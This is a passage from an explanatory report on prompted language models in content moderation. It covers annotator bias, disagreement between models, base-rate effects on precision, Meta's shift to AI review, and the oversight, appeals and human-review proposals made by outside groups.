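Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained harmless swearing. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how strongly some of these beliefs correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts.

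| Annotator's beliefs | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found these posts. The annotators' own race mattered less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

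Among the other posts, conservatives and people with traditional values found harmless swearing more offensive, although these correlations were weaker (0.17 and 0.25). Black and white participants didn't differ in how offensive they found African American English. A panel with more conservatives would therefore probably label more swearing and less anti-Black prejudice as toxic, so changing the panel can change which posts count as toxic as well as how many.

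These results come from only fifteen hand-picked posts. But in a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and the main links between beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts were in the same direction. Conservatives in that study also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

The researchers then compared Perspective API's scores with the ratings in the second study. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective underestimates anti-Black toxicity much as the high-scoring annotators do. The evidence is weak because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and because annotators who rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist would show a low correlation with any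 score, since their ratings hardly varied.

For ModelCitizens, Suvarna and colleagues collected six ratings of each post, three from members of the group it was about and three from other people. Members and outsiders reached different labels on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews. But in posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

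Two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree on some posts, so group membership doesn't explain all of the 27.5%. Annotators often disagreed in general, with agreement between 0.30 and 0.47 (where 0 is chance), depending on the group a post was about.

### Moderators who overrule each other

Moderators know their community's rules better than crowdworkers do, but they disagree with each other too. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million approvals and removals from the public logs of 24 subreddits. About one in seven of these actions involved a case on which different moderators had taken opposite actions. Most of these subreddits are political or controversial, so such disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

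In many of the disputes, a person was correcting crude software. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. For example, a word filter for racism removed a joke because its author called himself a "europoor". Another breakdown in the paper puts 54% of disputed actions in cases with no bot at all, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, probably because moderators have to guess what a troll intends.

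The researchers gave six models a comment along with its community's description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They counted the last action in the log as the correct answer. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. On disputes between human moderators it scored 0.51, about what random guessing would give if approvals and removals were equally common.

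That low score doesn't necessarily mean the model judged badly, because the "correct" answer was the decision of the last moderator to act. Alipour and colleagues argue that experienced moderators were correcting less experienced ones. But moderators who reversed a decision had served only 51 days longer on average, which is modest support for trusting the second decision over the first.

Removal logs have another weakness as a source of labels. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put the whole thread under review. A polite comment in a deleted thread can therefore be labelled "removed", and a model that approves it would get no credit.

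### Models disagree with each other too

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 958,500 hateful sentences. They built the sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]", sometimes followed by a call for harm, and filled in 125 groups. The systems were Perspective API, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four prompted models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each system scored every sentence from 0 to 1.

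Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. For sentences about Christians, the averages ran from 0.59 to 0.97.

Two services can give a sentence different scores and still agree on whether to flag it, because each has its own cut-off. OpenAI's service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63. The disagreement is clearer for friendly sentences. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scores for them averaged 0.03. Mistral's service seems to have reacted to the group's name, and OpenAI's to what the sentence said about the group.

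Fasching and Lelkes left hate speech undefined in their prompts to see each model's own concept of it. Whether an insult to "woke people" is hate speech depends on whether political groups count as protected, and careful human readers would also disagree about that. A prompt that listed the protected groups might remove much of the disagreement, but Fasching and Lelkes didn't test one.

A platform that replaces biased annotators with models will still get biased judgements. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research which found that people's biases depend on their background and group membership, while models' biases reflect their training data and developers' aims.

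Classifiers can also disagree for no meaningful reason. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same small language model 40 times on ToxiGen, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published classifier of the same design. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34% of the posts across four datasets.

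A post counts as a conflict if even one of the 35 models disagrees with the rest, so this percentage tends to rise as researchers add models. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of posts, which is a better guide to what would happen if a platform retrained its classifier and changed nothing else. Some of the conflicts involved posts on which every human annotator had agreed. Others are less surprising, because the published classifier was only 58% accurate on one of the datasets, and models with accuracy close to chance will often disagree.

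A frozen model doesn't have this problem, since nobody retrains it, but rewording its prompt can have a similar effect, as Palla and colleagues found with playlist requests.

### Other reasons why scores mislead

The Bluesky results showed that a model can score far higher on a test set full of violations than on random posts. Balanced test sets can inflate a system's scores in the same way.

Synthetic posts make it easy to change one thing at a time. Fasching and Lelkes could swap "Christians" for "Muslims" and keep the rest of the sentence identical. But their templates contain no jokes, coded words or replies, so the results are limited evidence about accuracy on real posts.

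Training data can inflate a score too. The published classifier that Gomez and colleagues used as their standard had been trained on ToxiGen. It was 83% accurate on other ToxiGen statements and between 58% and 68% accurate on three other datasets. A second set of classifiers had been trained on one of the test datasets, and their decisions on it rarely conflicted. Testing on posts from a dataset used in training can therefore hide arbitrary decisions as well as errors.

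An average can also hide poor results for one group. The table gives accuracy on ModelCitizens, where the correct label is the one members of the group chose.

| System | Posts about Black people | Posts about Latinos | Posts about women | All eight groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API | 50.7% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 53.5% | 63.2% | 73.8% | 63.6% |
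| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 60.3% | 73.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama fine-tuned on ModelCitizens | 71.8% | 67.6% | 85.0% | 75.2% |

Judging by the percentages, the test set has only about 70 posts about Black people and 110 about women, so a gap of a few points means little. The 20-point gap for OpenAI's service is probably too large to be chance, but the groups' different shares of toxic labels explain part of it. In the full dataset, 48% of the posts about Black people were labelled toxic, compared with 39% of those about women. If the test set has the same proportions, a program that never flagged anything would be right about 52% of the time for posts about Black people and 62% for posts about women. OpenAI's service did clearly better than that on posts about women, but barely better on posts about Black people.

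Many researchers don't check for such gaps. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy (2026) reviewed 56 studies of hate-speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. According to a summary in Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026), only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness. These figures describe what researchers tested, not how well the models did, so a system with no reported bias may not have been tested for it.

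### One standard or the judgement of a group?

Gomez and colleagues argue that moderation should follow rules. If a random seed decides whether a post stays up, they write, the platform is like a judge who flips a coin, and the procedure is unfair even when the verdict is right. The person whose post is removed can't tell that chance decided it, because that only becomes visible when someone compares several models. Gomez and colleagues base their argument on an international human rights treaty, though they acknowledge that it primarily binds states, not companies. Fasching and Lelkes add that inconsistent systems protect some groups better than others, and call for shared benchmarks and consistent cut-offs.

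A single standard also gives users a rule they can read and appeal to. But someone still has to write and interpret the rule, and Reddit moderators overruled each other while enforcing the same community's rules. Sap and colleagues also point out that some datasets are biased against African American English even though their annotators followed detailed definitions.

Suvarna and colleagues would instead treat the targeted group's judgement as correct. In a majority vote, that group is usually outnumbered. If one annotator in ten belongs to it, its members will form a majority on fewer than one in a hundred random panels of five.

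Their results give this approach only modest support. A Llama model trained on group members' labels was 75.2% accurate, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels. But a model trained on both sets combined reached 74.9%, a difference of two posts on the 669-post test. The test also used group members' labels as the correct answers, which favoured the model trained on them. Members of a group also disagree with one another, as Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge. In the study by Sap and colleagues, an annotator's beliefs were more informative than their race.

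A team that wants a single standard should write the rule into the prompt, including the definition, the protected groups and the exceptions, and ask whether the post breaks that rule rather than whether it is offensive. The people who label the test posts should use the same written rule. If they still disagree, the team should check whether the rule is ambiguous before attributing errors to the model.

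A team that wants a group's judgement has to name the group in the prompt, for example by asking "Would most Muslim readers take this as an attack on them?" The team can also add examples that members of the group have labelled. The model may answer with a stereotype of what Muslims think, so the team needs labels from members to check its answers. The improvement on ModelCitizens came from fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence that such a question works in a prompt.

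The platform can also prompt the model to estimate what share of readers would object to a post. If three of five annotators called the post toxic, the correct answer is 0.6. Sap and colleagues recommend predicting this kind of variation instead of a single majority label. But the platform must choose the share at which it removes a post, so it still sets a standard of its own.

For most platforms, a written rule is probably a better basis for removing posts than group members' judgement, because users can know the rule in advance. Group members' judgement seems most useful when the rule depends on how they understand a word, as with an exception for reclaimed slurs.

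With either approach, the team should count errors on posts where the annotators agreed unanimously separately from errors on posts where they split. If a new prompt's five-point gain comes only from posts that divided the annotators three to two, the model may have switched from one side of the disagreement to the other without getting better at recognising abuse.

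## What happens when platforms rely on prompted models?

Most of the public evidence about language models in everyday moderation comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In May 2025 the company reported that the models outperformed people in "select policy areas", according to the US public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside firms for review (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the new tools build on large language models, and names Accenture as one of the firms that supply human moderators.

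### What Meta has deployed

The change has gone faster than "the next few years" suggests. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which relays a Financial Times report from June 2026, language models were by then handling half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The plan also covers adverts, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). These review requests are only part of all moderation, because older classifiers already screened posts before any person saw them.

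Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. These percentages don't show what share of decisions the models or the people get wrong. In The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider says that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly limit their reach, and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid rollout. Meta rejects the criticism and denies that it is making the change to save money, although the expected savings run to billions of dollars a year.

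The test results Meta published in March are promising, but they are weak evidence about toxic content because they mostly concern fraud, impersonation and sexual solicitation. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A model that recognises a fake shop from its low prices and odd web address may still misread a sarcastic remark about immigrants.

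It's also unclear how far Meta's systems depend on prompting, because the company doesn't explain how much of its policy goes into the prompt and how much the models learn in training. Meta trained its models partly on decisions that human reviewers made in appeals, and it recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

Meta compares a model with the company's most experienced reviewers before the model makes real decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased rollout in which a model takes over only after it has consistently beaten the existing system in all tests. This standard is sensible, but a model can do better on average and still do worse in one language. Meta says the new systems expand coverage from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online. The poor results in Amharic show that a system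 can cover a language without moderating it well.

Other companies have disclosed much less. A Google engineer told a conference how the company vets social media posts before showing them in its "Perspectives" search feature, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. OpenAI uses language models to check content on its own services. Neumann and colleagues write that cost, bias and weaker performance outside English have kept such models from wider independent use, but expect these obstacles to shrink.

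### One million posts

The rarity of harmful posts matters even more at the scale of a whole platform. On the random Bluesky posts in ModerationBench, 2.7% of them harmful, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. At those rates, one million posts would give these results:

- Harmful posts: 0.027 × 1,000,000 = 27,000
- Caught: 0.67 × 27,000 = about 18,100
- Missed: about 8,900
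- All flags: 18,100 / 0.55 = about 32,900
- Harmless posts flagged: 32,900 − 18,100 = about 14,800

The model would wrongly flag about 14,600 of the 973,000 harmless posts, or 1.5%. These figures are rough because the test had so few harmful posts. Based on the 95% interval for recall, the number of harmful posts caught could range from about 13,000 to 21,900.

The next table keeps the same error rates (67% of harmful posts caught and 1.5% of harmless ones flagged) and changes only the prevalence.

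| Harmful share of posts | Caught | Missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 67,000 | 33,000 | 13,700 | 0.83 |
| 2.7% | 18,100 | 8,900 | 14,800 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 6,700 | 3,300 | 15,100 | 0.31 |
| 0.15% | 1,000 | 500 | 15,200 | 0.06 |

The bottom row is plausible. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with Bluesky's 2.7%, because Meta counts views instead of posts and the figure covers a single category. But a platform that looks for one rare kind of harm will probably need a much stricter cut-off than the benchmark's.

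Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. In the example above, false alarms are about 1.5% of all posts, at least 15 times Meta's share. The platforms differ, and a flagged post isn't always removed. Still, a company that let such a model delete posts without further checks could expect to wrongly remove a far larger share of posts than Meta reports.

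Meta's figure is less reassuring than it looks because it measures mistaken removals as a share of all content, not of removals. If Meta removed 1% of all content, fewer than one removal in ten would be wrong, but if it removed only 0.2%, up to half could be. Many people may also be affected, since users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million pieces.

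Meta plans to use AI to measure prevalence as well, which could hide errors. If the model that enforces the rules misses a coded insult, a similar model will probably miss it when measuring how much abuse remains, and the published prevalence will be too low. People would still need to label a random sample to check the figure.

### A cheap filter first and people last

Platforms can reduce cost and error by reviewing posts in stages. A small classifier screens every post and passes the suspicious ones to a language model, which clears some and flags others. People then check the uncertain or serious flags.

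Published speeds from 2026 suggest how much computing this saves. In the ModerationBench study, Gemma 4 31B judged about 49 posts with pictures a minute on one high-end processor, so a million posts would take 14 days. A small BERT model takes a few hundredths of a second per comment. At 0.03 seconds each, a million comments would take about eight hours. If the BERT model cleared 90% of them, Gemma would need 34 hours for the rest. The two stages together would take about an eighth as long as Gemma alone.

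Human moderators would probably still be the largest expense. If a moderator spends 30 seconds on each post, checking 32,900 flagged posts takes about 274 hours. That is far less than the 8,300 hours needed to read all million posts, but much more than the computing time.

Staged review can also miss more abuse than the language model alone would, because the language model never receives posts that the classifier has cleared. Suppose the classifier forwards 95% of harmful posts to the language model, which alone would catch 67% of all harmful posts. Together they catch between 62% and 67%, depending on how many of the same posts they both miss.

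The loss could be far worse for hate expressed without hateful words. The BERT-type classifiers in SoftHateBench caught only 17% of the hostile arguments that named a group. If a platform used them as a first stage, the whole system would catch at most 17% of such arguments, however good the language model behind them was. The platform can lower the classifier's cut-off, but then it has to send more posts to the expensive language model.

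Human review of flagged posts doesn't solve this problem. If the moderators in the example made no mistakes, they would clear all 14,800 false alarms, but the 8,900 missed posts would stay online unless someone reported them. A platform can estimate how many harmful posts it is missing by having people read a random sample of the posts its system cleared. In the example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 90 harmful posts.

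### Which posts should people see?

A platform could send human reviewers the posts on which the model is least confident, but some models' confidence scores are too close together to be a good guide. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's scores were more useful for this than Laya's. Jev's could support selective review in several settings, although they weren't consistently calibrated.

One way to evaluate a prompted model is to measure the share of posts it answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, together with its accuracy on those posts. Suppose a model is that confident about 700 of 1,000 posts and gets 95% of them right. People would review the other 300 and miss the 35 errors among the 700. If 2.7% of posts are harmful, the 1,000 posts include only 27 harmful ones, and the 35 errors could include all of them. The platform should therefore check confident "safe" answers and confident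 "harmful" answers separately.

Confidence also has nothing to do with how much damage a mistake does. A platform could take that into account by sending a post to a person whenever

(1 − *c*) × *H* > *R*

A platform should send a decision to a person when (1 − *c*) × *H* > *R*, where *c* is the model's confidence, *H* is the harm of a wrong decision and *R* is the cost of a human review. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and the model is 95% confident. If wrongly hiding a joke does 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.5, and the platform can leave the decision to the model. If wrongly closing someone's account does 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 25, so a person should decide. Values for *H* and *R* are hard to choose, and the rule fails if the model is right only 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence.

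Meta's policy follows similar reasoning. People still make the final decision on appeals against account closures and decide what to report to law enforcement.

### What outside groups want

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, broadly welcomed the March announcement. In the response *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues list benefits that the Board has sought for years, such as fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up in a fast-moving crisis. They want regular audits of how the models perform in practice and urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

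The Board argued in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that companies should build free expression and human rights into such tools from the start. In October 2026, it asked for public evidence in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. It wants to know how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how appeals should work. The Board will use the answers in a report with guidance for all companies.

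The report will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's system, so readers may have to take some of the findings on trust. Published error rates for each language and type of rule would let other researchers check those findings.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, accepts that automated moderation is permanent and focuses on the conditions under which it is used. The group is particularly concerned about journalists, activists and marginalised groups, whose posts automated systems often remove by mistake. Some of these losses are hard to reverse. For example, a system that deletes violent footage as extremism may delete evidence of war crimes.

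In a second article, EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have made the platform unusable. The figure is for older algorithms and may not apply to language models. EFF also cites 2025 research that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels for content in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hire too few annotators who speak these languages. A prompted model may need fewer labels for training, but the company still needs reliable ones to test whether it works.

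CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, is more concerned about abuse that models miss. In its reply to the Board, it describes an Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust and refers to Jews with a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". To interpret the video correctly, a model has to connect the emoji with the picture and the number six million.

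CyberWell also points out that hate can appear in usernames, comments and audio, and that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against large accounts that repeatedly post it. Although a model given only the post cannot favour popular accounts, the platform still can, by exempting those accounts or sending their posts to a different queue. CyberWell wants companies to consider these problems when they design, test and supervise their systems, so an audit should cover the whole process, not just the model's answers.

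### What happens to human reviewers

The Board and EFF hope language models will spare people from looking at horrific material. Moderators often do this work for little pay, and it can seriously damage their mental health. Meta says AI will take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, so this benefit seems realistic.

However, some of the harm may only shift to the people who label material to train the models, since they also have to look at it. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 *Time* investigation into Kenyan contractors who earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content for an earlier ChatGPT model.

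The reviewers may also lose their jobs. Outside contractors will lose theirs first, as Meta lets their contracts expire. In February 2026 Meta ended a contract in Kenya, and more than 1,000 annotators lost their work. That was a month before the announcement about content enforcement, so the two may not be connected.

The remaining reviewers will probably see fewer obvious violations and more posts on which the model is unsure. Thirty seconds may be too little for such a post, so a company that halves the number of cases shouldn't expect to halve the hours of review. It will also collect fewer of the human decisions it needs to test and retrain its models.

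### Appeals and explanations

An appeals process can correct a false alarm only if the post's author appeals. If a platform removed all 14,800 harmless posts in the example, and one author in ten appealed and won, about 13,300 posts would stay down. Appeals therefore can't make up for a model that removes too much. A low appeal rate doesn't show that users are satisfied, either, since many people won't bother to appeal the removal of a joke.

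Users can still appeal when Meta removes a post, but its promise that people make the final decision covers only account closures. EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals promptly and users to be able to explain the context. The chance to explain may matter as much as the human moderator, because a model that reads the same post with the same prompt will probably reach the same verdict, and a person who sees only the post may do so too. For example, "You should go home" reads differently once the author explains that she was writing to her sister.

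Language models can also give users a reason for each decision. The Board lists better explanations as a likely benefit, and Meta's new support assistant is meant to help people see why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. But the stated reason may not be the real one, and a user whose notice cites the wrong rule will appeal on the wrong grounds. A notice that quotes both the rule and the offending words would at least let the user spot the error. EFF also wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation in a decision.

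EFF recommends more broadly that automated tools should help human moderators, not replace them. How realistic this is depends on the platform's size. At the rates in the example, confirming every flag on Bluesky's 3.7 million daily posts would take about 130 people working eight hours a day. Meta, with 200 billion pieces of content a quarter, would need about 76,000. It might need fewer with a stricter cut-off, but the cost would still be very high.

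Having people decide every appeal would take much less work than having them review every removal. If users appealed a tenth of removals, reviewers would have a tenth as many cases. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards that EFF asks companies to adopt, permit automated removal when there is sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. For a very large platform, automated removal of clear violations with human appeals is probably the most critics can realistically expect.

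### Can a prompt govern a community?

Greater accuracy wouldn't answer Neumann and colleagues' objection to relying on prompted models. They see moderation as a way for a community to govern itself, in which members discuss hard cases, challenge decisions and change the rules. A language model can't take responsibility for a decision, so they conclude that it should only assist people or supplement their discussions.

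The argument against relying on prompted models is strongest for forums run by volunteers. When a volunteer removes a borderline comment, other moderators may object, and the discussion can lead to a better rule. If a model makes the decision, the volunteers may never see the comment, and they gradually lose the knowledge they need to revise the rules. They may also start writing rules that the model can apply instead of the rules their members want. Since people adapt their posts to avoid detection, some moderators may keep the prompt secret, and then members can't read the instructions used to decide what stays up.

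Policy specialists at large platforms already write rules for human moderators to enforce, and the moderators and outside experts help them find gaps in the rules. When the specialists write a policy prompt instead, the model follows a badly worded rule without flagging the problem.

Neumann and colleagues base their case on reasoning and earlier research, without comparing communities that use a model with ones that don't. The opposite effect is also possible, since volunteers who no longer have to delete hundreds of obvious insults may have more time to discuss difficult posts. But the worry about losing control is well founded, because GPT-3.5's enforcement of Reddit rules changed sharply after an update even though the prompts stayed the same.

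A forum could keep some of the benefits of both automated and volunteer moderation by letting the model remove clear violations and sending volunteers the uncertain cases, all appeals and a random sample of the model's other decisions. Appeals come only from people whose posts the model removed, so without the random sample, the volunteers would never see the abuse that the model wrongly left up and would have no reason to change the rule that allowed it.
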